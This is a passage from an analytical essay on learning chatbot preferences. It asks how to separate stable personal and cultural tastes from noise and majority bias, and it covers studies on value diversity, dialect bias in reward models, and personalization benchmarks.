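The method finds personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with known tastes, and the preferences fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about 40 percentage points better than those fitted to another user. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

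They caution that these tests don't rule out preferences that are weaker or take a form their method can't represent. All their results rely on one reward model to convert replies into numbers, and even in the simulation, the method matched only about half the users to their own tastes. The planted preference was also fairly easy to find, because it was half as large as the typical difference between two replies and everyone in a group shared it, whereas real users may each have a different combination of tastes.

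*PERSONAJUDGE* reports slightly more success with a different method. The researchers showed language models up to eight of a rater's past judgments and asked them to predict whether she would next choose the first reply, the second, or "neutral". When a rater departed from the consensus, the predictions matched her answer 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Always predicting the consensus would get none of these cases right, but guessing at random would get 33.3%.

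Stronger evidence of personal preferences is that a rater's own examples worked better than another rater's, by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. The examples were most useful when they included the rater's spoken explanation of her choices, which makes sense because a choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. With eight such examples, the best combination of settings reached 58.1% accuracy on all harmlessness items, compared with 48.2% for the same model without examples.

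On average, though, the system was not reliably better than predicting each rater's most frequent answer. Among the ten people who judged both harmlessness and helpfulness, the rate of choosing "neutral" in one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate in the other. This difference between people is lasting, but it may reflect a habit of answering rather than a preference for one kind of reply. The study used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones might learn more from the same examples.

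### Shared and private taste

Psychologists who study beauty can separate personal taste from noise by asking people to judge the same things twice. Suppose people rate 100 faces and do so again a month later. A person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70, and the ratings of two different people correlate at 0.35. In a simple model, the variation in ratings then has three parts:

- 35% is shared taste, which makes different people agree.
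- 70% − 35% = 35% is private taste, which recurs in one person's ratings but which other people don't share.
- 100% − 70% = 30% is noise, which doesn't recur even in the same person's ratings.

Without the second round, the researchers would know only that 65% of the variation wasn't shared, and they could mistake all of it for private taste.

According to studies Higashi cites, personal taste accounts for about half of the variation in judgments of attractiveness, and experience shapes differences in taste more than genes do. Earlier studies also found that people agree less about artworks and abstract images than about faces and landscapes.

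Higashi's own analysis shows a similar contrast between faces and art. In one dataset of faces, the average rating predicted an individual's ratings with a correlation of 0.590, and adding a profile based on 20 of that person's ratings raised the correlation to 0.622. For artworks, a profile based on 20 ratings raised the correlation by 0.092, about three times as much, and one based on 100 ratings raised it by 0.123. People agreed least about jokes, where the correlation with the average was only 0.34. Profiles did not detectably improve predictions of how pleasant people found smells, but that study had only 55 participants.

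A person can have a stable preference even if her individual judgments are erratic. In another of Higashi's datasets, 1,682 people repeatedly arranged 20 faces on a screen. One half of a person's trials predicted the other half with a correlation of only about 0.31. Yet when Higashi estimated each person's profile from two separate sets of trials, the estimates agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77. A developer who discarded everyone with erratic answers would lose some people whose preferences they could have learned by asking a few more questions.

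### Why lasting tastes are hard to find in chatbot data

Lasting tastes in art can be consistent with the failure to find any in PRISM or Community Alignment, because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of each disagreement, whereas Eldagla and colleagues looked for preferences that a person keeps from one pair to the next. Suppose 100 raters always choose a reply by its length, and half of them pick the longer one each time. Every disagreement is then about length. If the same 50 people always want more detail, a profile can predict their choices. If everyone wants detail about some subjects and brevity about others, the vote totals may be the same, but nobody has a general preference about length for a profile to record.

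Stable preferences are also easier to detect in some kinds of data than in others. People in Higashi's main dataset of artworks rated a median of 479 works each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The works came from 26 styles, both abstract and figurative, so raters had many chances to show a general preference. When chatbot users choose between two replies, each choice gives less information than two scores would, and the replies are often similar. Users also ask about many subjects, so few of their choices may bear on any one preference. Someone who doesn't care about length has about a 30% chance of picking the longer reply at least 9 times out of 15, but only about a 0.2% chance of picking it at least 135 times out of 225. Picking the longer reply 60% of the time is therefore much stronger evidence of a preference over 225 choices than over 15.

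More data would not improve predictions much if a preference seldom affects the choice. Suppose one user in ten has the opposite preference about religious language to the rest of the population, and religious language affects the choice in one pair out of 50. Even a perfect profile of those users would correct the prediction for at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of all pairs. The uncertainty in the Community Alignment result is about the same size, so the test could easily miss this preference, even though it could matter a great deal to a user who is grieving.

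The null result is therefore stronger evidence against large differences that affect most choices than against rare ones. It also means a company can't assume a profile contains someone's taste just because software produced it. None of these studies establishes what share of the deviations in chatbot data are stable preferences. To estimate that share, researchers would need people to judge a representative set of pairs more than once. *PERSONAJUDGE* acknowledges that it didn't retest its raters, so nobody knows how well even a perfect simulation could have done. If a rater gives the same answer only 70% of the time, for example, a system can't be expected to predict her answers much better than that.

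### What repeated questions can establish

Asking the same question again would help the developer in the example, who received 18 votes for reply B, tell real preferences from random choices. If the same 100 people judge the pair a second time, all eight who prefer B choose it again, and so do about five of the ten who first chose it at random. Among people who choose B every time, the share who really prefer it rises from 44% (8 of 18) after one round to 62% (8 of 13) after two, about 76% after three and 93% after five. This assumes that people with a preference always choose the reply they prefer and that the others don't remember their earlier choices.

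Developers can reduce the effect of memory by spacing out repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Changing the wording and swapping the order of the replies would also show whether a rater is responding to the replies or just to how they appear on the screen. Developers should apply the same checks to raters who agree with the majority, since ten of the 82 votes for A were also noise.

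A preference can pass all these tests without being legitimate. Someone who thinks that 17 × 24 is 398 may prefer the wrong answer every time. A user may always enjoy flattery that misleads her, and a prejudice can be very consistent. Raters can also be consistent while interpreting the criteria differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may repeat their own answers a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues recognize that consistency checks can't detect this and suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. If raters differ only in how they read the word, clearer instructions may remove the disagreement.

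A preference can also fail a test of stability and still deserve respect. A grieving user may want religious consolation on the day of a funeral and help with paperwork a week later. Neither preference is careless, and a good reply should fit what she wants at the time. People who are asked for the first time whether a chatbot should take sides in politics may have to form a view as they answer. If they later change their minds because they have thought about it more, the inconsistency is a sign of care.

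Repetition is good evidence that a deviation from the majority isn't random, but whether a system should respect the deviation depends on other things, such as whether it rests on a mistake and whether acting on it would harm someone. Requiring a long record of consistent choices before respecting an unusual preference would be unfair, because frequent users could meet the requirement more easily than occasional ones, and preferences about common subjects would be easier to prove than preferences about rarer ones, such as grief. A user's statement that she wants a religious reply is better evidence of what she wants than a profile inferred from her choices about recipes and spelling.

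## Deviations that express culture or values

A lasting preference may come from a person's faith, upbringing or the way people around her speak. Such preferences are good candidates for legitimate deviations, since a person can hold them without having overlooked anything. But a rater can express a value only if the replies she compares differ on it, and often they don't.

### When every reply leans the same way

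Zhang and colleagues, who built the five-country Community Alignment dataset, first tested how well chatbots' replies cover people's values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations. For each prompt, they selected two responses that leaned in opposite directions on some value and one that was balanced. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among these three responses and a default one from the language model Llama 3.3.

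The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. A participant's score on the first dimension is the average of her choices, with 0 for a traditional response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular one. The second is scored the same way. In every country most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values.

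Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in their own words, and an automated judge compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of the human scores. The researchers counted a person as a match if, on both dimensions, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. If the two minimums were 0.55 and 0.60, for example, a person with scores of 0.50 and 0.90 would not match. The 41% therefore does not measure how often the models gave people the answer they wanted. The models leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

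The 41% figure is rough because each person's score averages only about seven choices, if the roughly 14 of 20 prompts that concerned these two dimensions were divided evenly between them. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically land about 0.15 from the midpoint. Random choices therefore account for some of the spread between people. They also pull the human average towards the middle, which exaggerates its distance from the models.

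The models' narrow range of replies doesn't depend on the survey, and it matters more for preference learning. Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Four candidates produced this way included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, averaged across the models, and at least one survival response only 30% of the time. Sampling words more randomly didn't reliably help.

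This hides preferences because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. If neither reply uses religious language, the weight a user places on it has no effect on the gap. She picks the warmer or the shorter reply, as anyone else might, and her record looks like agreement with the majority. Recruiting more raters who share her faith wouldn't help, because they would face the same replies. If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, a set of four replies contains at least one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴), and a pair offers a choice between a religious and a secular reply less than 8% of the time.

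People cannot vote for a kind of reply they are not shown, even if most of them would prefer it. If 60% of people wanted a religious reply, a dataset containing only secular replies would not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by having an automated judge label responses to the PRISM prompts according to a single value, as a user with a consistent preference would. They then used these labels to adapt two Llama models by several methods. When the candidate responses came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the chosen value barely more than the originals, even though one set of candidates came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Models trained on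 these responses beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the test shows what a system can learn from such data but doesn't measure whether real users were happier.

Community Alignment uses this method for most of its candidates. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, who explained 44% of their choices. A system can only learn preferences that raters had a chance to express, but varied candidates may not be enough for it to learn them. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting deviations for 200 users in this dataset did not improve predictions.

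### More than one acceptable answer

Even when raters see varied replies, picking a single winner can discard others that are just as good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent to show how two answers can both be acceptable. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. A rater in Kuala Lumpur may think of 1957 and a rater in Sabah of 1963. Both have the history right but understand the question differently. If the training data record only that 1957 won, the system can't distinguish 1963 from a false date such as 1975.

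The dates are only an illustration. In their experiment, Chua and colleagues asked Malaysians to mark each of three chatbot replies to a prompt as acceptable or not and give a short reason. The prompts drew on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, including religion, language and labour. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants judging each prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), more than one reply was acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

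This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of the replies they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a reply would have received at least two of three votes about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one such reply. Chua and colleagues point out that participants who accepted more replies did not tend to accept less popular ones, but random acceptance would produce the same result.

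The written reasons are better evidence that people saw merit in more than one reply. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted a reply that explained the tension between national identity and office customs. These are selected examples, but they show how a person can think one reply is best without thinking the others are wrong, which a forced choice would hide.

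The study provides less evidence about minorities, because the replies it calls hidden had majority support. Three raters are too few to detect a minority view reliably. If one in ten Malaysians holds a view, there is a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen Malaysians holds it, and a less than 3% chance that at least two do, which is enough for a majority. Chua and colleagues also assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah could go to three people from elsewhere.

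### A different threshold or a misreading

When two raters disagree about whether something is offensive, one may have misread it, or they may draw the line in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for evidence of this difference in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In the test set, the raters disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (43%), nobody chose "normal", and they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

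Muhumuza and colleagues used the highlights to test whether careless reading could explain these disputes. A rater who misreads a post should tend to highlight different words from one who reads it properly. But in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two raters' highlights overlapped by more than half, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Highlights overlapped about as much between raters who disagreed as between raters who agreed.

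That makes inattention a poor explanation for many of the disputes, but it doesn't rule out misunderstanding. Two people may highlight the same slur when only one of them realizes that the writer belongs to the group it refers to and is joking with a friend. To find out whether raters misunderstood a post, researchers would need to ask them what they thought the writer meant.

HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the outvoted raters shared a culture or were just unusually strict or lenient. A rater outvoted by two others may even belong to the majority of the population. The evidence therefore supports the claim in the paper's title better for minority judgments than for the values of any minority group.

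The majority label conceals how uncertain these cases are. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on majority labels, and it matched the label on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. A second classifier, which learned the proportions of votes, and a third, which had a separate output for each of 106 raters, did no better on the disputed posts. Some drop is unavoidable because a prediction that matches the outvoted rater counts as an error. But on posts where the raters were split between hateful and offensive, the first classifier's average confidence in its errors was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the third classifier.

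*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) has better evidence that its raters were careful. It collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. On hidden test items with clear answers, every rater was right at least 95% of the time. When 96 comments reappeared in later batches, raters repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments that each Moroccan rater called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%, even though all three judged the same comments.

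A careless rater should fail the clear items and contradict herself, so these differences probably reflect different thresholds. Bazaid and Zubiaga caution that the test items don't show how well raters handle borderline comments. They know more about their raters than Muhumuza and colleagues do, but three people can't represent a country. Each group had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on what demeans women. Each group also judged only comments in its own dialect, so a difference between Egyptian and Moroccan results could come from the comments, the culture or the particular raters.

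The study also shows that a consensus in one community can be a deviation elsewhere. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave the language model GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism as the raters. They examined 89 comments that the model flagged as sexist but that the raters' majority and smaller models trained on the raters' labels did not. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or prescribed modest behaviour, such as a comment telling a woman that Muslim women must wear the hijab. All three raters had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga leave open whether the model is biased against religious content or applies a different view of gender. Treating either the raters' majority or the model's answer as correct would settle that question by definition.

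### Dialect and "quality"

Dialect is a harder case because people often mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for bad English. Developers have long used "quality" to describe the texts a language model should learn from. GPT-3's developers (2020) scored web pages with a filter trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

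Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores, but the individual effects were modest. Doubling local home values, for example, raised the average score by about one percentage point. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Such differences might be acceptable if the filter measured something a reader could be mistaken about, but it measured how closely a text resembled the examples its developers had chosen. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, and the filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

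That study measured place and wealth, not dialect. More direct evidence concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAL. It also reports that AAL makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

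Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether reward models treat the dialect differently. They took 1,843 preference pairs written mostly in mainstream English and used software to translate the prompts and responses into AAL. They then ran 17 reward models on both versions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model still score the preferred response higher? | All 17 were less accurate in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average; the drop was statistically significant for 12 |
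| Does the same response score lower in AAL? | Yes for all 17 with software translations; with human-written pairs, 6 favoured mainstream English, 9 favoured AAL and 2 showed no clear difference |
| Does a prompt in AAL earn a reply in AAL a higher score? | No; all 17 scored mainstream replies higher |

The loss of accuracy is the clearest failure. To the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave a number. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply with the number higher. The request is the same, so if refusing is better in one dialect, it is better in the other. No difference in taste could justify the change. (Mire and colleagues assume that translation leaves the better response unchanged, and they checked this only to a limited extent.)

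The lower scores for AAL are harder to interpret. AAL speakers found that translations from one of the tools preserved meaning well but sounded only moderately natural, so reward models may have penalized unnatural phrasing. The mixed results for human-written texts fit this explanation, although most of those texts came from social media and had no prompts, unlike the data that reward models usually score.

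*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that most of the reward models it tested scored the two dialects differently, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Words and word fragments found only in AAL received higher scores than those found only in standard English. The models therefore did not consistently penalize AAL, but a score that changes with dialect when the content stays the same is still a poor measure of quality.

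Comparing texts side by side may add to the problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models judged tweets in AAL more harshly even when shown one tweet at a time, and that the bias grew when they compared a tweet with a standard English version. Preference data consist of such comparisons, though this experiment doesn't show that human raters behave the same way.

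The grammar of AAL allows leaving out "is" in "What my partner iPhone PIN?", so the omission is not an error by the mistake test, and a rater who marks it as one is mistaken about the dialect. A reader who doesn't know AAL may find a reply in it hard to follow, but that makes the reply unsuitable for her, not bad in general. Someone may also need a particular variety for a purpose, such as a letter in the style a court expects. Without such a purpose, preferring one dialect to another is a matter of taste, and calling mainstream English "higher quality" treats one group's way of speaking as the standard for everyone.

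### Conditions for a legitimate deviation

Chua and colleagues count a reply as valid if it is acceptable from a "legitimate" cultural or other point of view, which leaves open what makes a point of view legitimate. Four conditions seem plausible:

- Stability: the person would choose the same way again in similar circumstances.
- Intelligible reasons: other people can understand what she sees in the reply, even if they don't like it.
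- Adequate information: her preference doesn't depend on a mistake about relevant facts.
- No wrong to others: satisfying it doesn't treat anyone else unjustly.

Four invented cases can test them. The grieving user wants a religious reply. Another user wants a chatbot to answer her in AAL. An employer wants a chatbot to rank job applicants who write in AAL below others with the same qualifications. A student from a poor family asks about her future and always prefers replies about local jobs to replies about college, because she grew up assuming she could never afford college.

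| Preference | Stable? | Intelligible? | Informed? | Wrongs others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious consolation | Yes, when she is grieving | Yes | Yes, unless it depends on a checkable error | No |
| Replies in AAL | Yes, though perhaps not for every task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking AAL speakers lower | Often | Yes, as a prejudice | Often not | Yes |
| Local jobs over college | Yes | Yes | Not if she doesn't know about financial aid | No |

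Requiring a preference to be stable is reasonable if the requirement allows for changing circumstances, but requiring intelligible reasons is more problematic. A developer who has never prayed may not understand why a prayer's wording matters, so "other people" has to include those who share the practice. Even then, someone who prefers short replies may have no reason beyond liking them. Intelligible reasons are therefore better treated as evidence that a preference is real than as a requirement.

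The information condition is more workable if it covers only facts that people can check and that bear on the choice. If it required true beliefs about everything, nobody could decide whether the religious user's preference was legitimate without first deciding whether her religion was true. The preference for 398 as the product of 17 and 24 fails the narrower condition, and so does an employer's belief that AAL speakers don't know grammar.

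The employer might accept the correction and still want the same ranking. His preference would then be stable, intelligible and informed, and only the fourth condition would exclude it. The worry is plausible, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* warns that applicants who write in AAL could get fewer interviews than equally qualified applicants who don't.

Wronging people has to mean more than displeasing them. A secular rater may dislike religious consolation, but he isn't wronged when another user receives it. If his dislike were enough, the majority could veto any minority preference by objecting to it. It also matters whose replies a preference affects. Someone who wants to receive replies in mainstream English wrongs nobody. But if she marks down AAL whenever she rates replies meant for others, the same preference can affect people who want AAL. Developers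 could then apply her preference in her own user profile and still have good reason to keep it out of the population reward.

If the student doesn't know that she could get a grant, her preference fails the information condition, and a good reply would tell her about it. If she learns about the grant and still prefers to work near home, she may want to stay with her family, or she may have stopped wanting what she long thought she couldn't have. Philosophers call the second an adaptive preference. It can meet all four conditions even though she might never have formed it in fairer circumstances.

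A fifth condition that excluded any preference that comes from hardship would rule out far too much, including the thrift of someone who grew up poor and the faith of someone who turned to religion after a loss. It would also allow developers to overrule disadvantaged people more often than anyone else. It is better to answer the student's question about local jobs and mention the grant, so that she knows the alternative, without repeatedly steering her towards college.

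The same doubt can apply to dialect. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which some AAL speakers described the frustration of switching to mainstream English to get better results from speech recognition and chatbots. An AAL speaker who writes to a chatbot in mainstream English may prefer to write that way, or she may have learned that AAL doesn't work as well. Her choice would be better evidence of her preference if the chatbot worked equally well in both.

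Majority preferences should meet the same conditions. Most raters may prefer a confident wrong answer or dislike a dialect out of prejudice, and their number doesn't make either preference more legitimate.

### Groups and individuals

Some of these preferences are more common in certain groups, but it would be a mistake for developers to infer them from a user's nationality, religion or race. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples. A system that assumed every young Malay held this view would misdescribe about one in four, who are a minority within their own group.

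Not all speakers of African American Language (AAL) want a chatbot to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Developers who built a chatbot to answer every AAL speaker in AAL would still be assuming that they all want the same thing.

Using more demographic categories helps only up to a point. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often people in different groups declared a tie between models. In both the United States and the United Kingdom, the tie rate for people of a given ethnicity and political affiliation often differed from what each factor separately would predict. Age and politics also interacted in the United Kingdom, but much less in the United States, so a rule that works in one country may fail in another.

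*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a way to test how much nationality adds to other social characteristics as a predictor. The method scores how well a language model's answers match each person's values, then tries to predict those scores from country alone, other social characteristics alone, and both together. This can show which characteristics matter across a population, but a characteristic that matters on average can still be a poor guide to one person, as the Malaysian survey shows.

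Adding a group label to a user profile may also introduce new bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier research in which language models gave more positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will treat users more fairly when told who they are.

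Group data are still useful for checking whether a system works badly for some people or whether its candidate replies omit a common point of view. They can justify making religious consolation available, but not assuming that a particular user wants it because she comes from a religious country. A Saudi woman who asks what to wear to an interview may not want advice about modesty, even if every Saudi rater found such advice acceptable.

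## How calling the shared score quality changes what systems learn

The argument's fourth premise is that calling the shared score "quality" makes systems discount legitimate deviations. The name doesn't change the scores, so it matters only if it affects how developers use them. Developers decide which reply a new user gets, how far a system may adjust its replies for one person, and how to test whether a model is good. The studies below don't test the effect of the name alone, but they are relevant to the design choices it could encourage.

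### The reply a new user gets

In a simplified, invented example, the population reward is 1.5 higher for the secular consolation than for the religious one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a user with no recorded choices an 82% chance of picking the secular reply. One user has a deviation of −3 on this pair, which makes her own gap −1.5, so she would pick the religious reply 82% of the time. When she first writes, the system has no record of her choices, so it gives her the secular reply.

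Whether the score is called popularity or quality, the reply most people choose is a sensible first guess for a user the chatbot knows nothing about. But developers who think of the score as popularity expect some users to want something else, so they have an obvious reason to let the chatbot ask a user what she would find comforting. If they think of it as quality, offering her the less popular religious reply looks like offering a worse one.

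### How much evidence a minority user needs

As the user makes choices, the system estimates her deviation and shrinks the estimate towards zero. Suppose it keeps a share n/(n + 10) of the deviation, where n is the number of choices she has made between religious and secular replies:

| Choices | Share of the deviation kept | Estimated deviation | Predicted gap | Predicted chance that she picks the secular reply |
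|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 1/3 | −1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 1/2 | −1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 2/3 | −2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 10/11 | −2.7 | −1.2 | 23% |

After five choices the system still predicts the majority's preference, and after 20 it predicts hers. (The table assumes that her choices point to a deviation of exactly −3 before shrinkage. A real estimate would jump around, especially at first.)

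A user with a gap of +1.5 has a preference just as strong as hers, but he gets the reply he wants from his first message, while she has to make more than ten choices first. In general, if the population gap is g and a user's deviation is −d, with d larger than g, the prediction switches to the reply that user prefers after 10g/(d − g) choices. A user with a milder preference for the religious reply (a deviation of −2) would need more than 30. The wait also grows with the majority's lead. If the population gap were 3 and her own gap were still −1.5, she would need more than 20 choices.

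Making her wait has a good statistical justification. If deviations follow a bell curve around zero, the formula n/(n + 10) gives the smallest average squared error when the noise in a single choice has ten times the variance of the deviations. With choices that noisy, a system that gave early clicks full weight would serve many people worse, including some in the minority. Eldagla and colleagues found something similar in real data, where fitting a new user's deviation to only five pairs made predictions less accurate.

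The reasonable amount of caution depends on how preferences vary. Suppose nine users in ten have a gap of +1.5 and one in ten has a gap of −1.5. If someone picks the religious reply once, she is still twice as likely to belong to the larger group as to the smaller one, so the system should wait for more evidence. If she picks it in four out of five comparisons, the chance that she belongs to the smaller group is 91%. A rule like the one in the table would still predict that she wants the secular reply, because it assumes that most people are close to the average and that large deviations are rare. Developers may not notice the problem if they choose the strength of shrinkage by its accuracy over all users, since 90% of them are in the larger group.

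The relevant choices may also take a long time to accumulate. If religious language affects one pair in 50, a user makes about 500 choices before ten of them are relevant. She can avoid the wait by asking for a religious reply, provided the system doesn't treat her request as just another noisy click.

So far, the delay comes from scarce data, not from the word "quality". The word matters more if developers limit personalization. Suppose they let taste change the gap between two replies by at most one point, so that it can't override a large difference in quality. The user's predicted gap then falls to +0.5 and stays there, even after 1,000 choices, so she never gets the religious reply that shrinkage alone would eventually have given her.

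The same limit would make sense if the secular reply scored 1.5 points higher because the other reply contained a dangerous error about medication. A user's preference for the error, however consistent, shouldn't override the correction. Whether the limit protects the user or disregards her preference depends on what the 1.5 points measure, and calling them quality assumes an answer. The fourth premise is most plausible for designs of this kind.

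### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. In Overton pluralism, a system presents a range of reasonable answers. In steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular perspective when asked. In distributional pluralism, it gives answers in the same proportions as a population would.

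If two replies are equally accurate and suit the purpose equally well, a score that measured only those merits would cancel out when the two are compared, so it wouldn't affect a choice between two good consolations. The population reward doesn't cancel out, because it also includes what most raters happened to like. Using it as a fixed quality term therefore affects all three forms.

To present a range of answers, developers need a rule for which answers are reasonable. A rule that includes every reply within one point of the best would exclude a history answer with a false date, if raters had marked it down heavily. It would also exclude the religious consolation, which is 1.5 points behind, leaving only secular replies.

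A steerable system does better, since the user's request can outweigh the quality term. If following her request is worth 2 points, the religious reply now leads by 0.5. But many religious replies would meet the request, and the population reward still ranks them. If most raters disliked religious language, a reply that mentions faith in passing will score higher than a prayer, so secular raters largely determine which religious reply the user gets.

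Matching a population's proportions is the easiest form to disrupt, because training for a high reward amplifies the majority's preference. Suppose a chatbot already gives the secular reply 82% of the time, as the raters did. Further training on the population reward raises this share to 95%, even with a strong penalty for changing the chatbot (β = 1). With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the religious reply appears about once in 15 million answers. A term for real quality would also change the proportions, but it should do so if the less common answer is a miscalculation.

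### A test of personal fit

Developers also need to decide which of two systems is better. Suppose 100 users ask for consolation, of whom 80 want a secular reply and 20 a religious one. One system always gives a secular reply, and another gives each user the reply they want. If the test asks users whether they got the reply they wanted, the first system scores 80% and the second 100%. If the test treats the majority's choice as the correct answer, the scores are reversed, and developers who rely on them would reject the system that satisfies everyone.

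*Personalized RewardBench* uses a separate answer key for each user. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that addresses them and another that deliberately avoids them. A reward model passes a question if it scores the first reply higher.

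The researchers wanted both replies to be good in general, so that only personal fit would separate them. Five annotators scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers rewrote the ones with problems. The average scores in the three subject areas fell within these ranges:

| | Replies that address the user's list | Replies that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
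| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

*Personalized RewardBench* describes the two sets as equivalent in general quality, which is only roughly true. The replies that avoid the list score about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on every general measure, a small gap next to the 3.4-point difference in personal fit. It may be impossible to separate helpfulness completely from personal fit, because a reply that ignores what someone asked for is less helpful to that person.

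Reward models that saw only the question and the replies, without any information about the user, should have scored about 50% if nothing but personal taste separated the replies. The best one scored between 72% and 76%, and several others reached about 70%. There are at least three possible reasons:

- What one user wants is often what most people would want. For a question about a problem at work, the user's list included communicating with a supervisor, which is good advice for almost anyone.
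- The replies that avoid the list are slightly worse in general, and reward models may detect this.
- The replies differ in style. Simple classifiers that looked only at features such as common function words, length and punctuation picked the right reply 61–65% of the time.

The researchers give the first explanation and argue that the models don't use style as a shortcut. When they paraphrased every reply, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that exact wording matters little, but a paraphrase can keep a reply's length and structure, so style could still contribute.

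A shared score can therefore serve individuals fairly well when they want roughly what everyone else wants. But the best reward model scored the wrong reply higher about a quarter of the time, while a language model that saw the user's list was right on 98–99% of items. A test of general quality would reveal few of these failures, because even the replies that avoid the list score above 4 out of 5 on every general measure.

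Treating a consensus as quality doesn't cause all the failures. A developer may accept that users differ and still not know how to use what a system has recorded about them. When the researchers gave ordinary reward models a selection of the user's past questions, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first used the history to predict what the user would want from the answer.

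Even a benchmark of personal fit may be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. The researchers used six reward models to select a small chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot, then measured how well the replies met users' requirements. The rank correlation between these results and the benchmark scores was only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, and six models provide weak evidence. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the second-best replies by both methods. The correlations were higher than those for earlier personalized benchmarks, but they don't support the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts a reward model's performance in use.

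### Twenty-five ratings per reply

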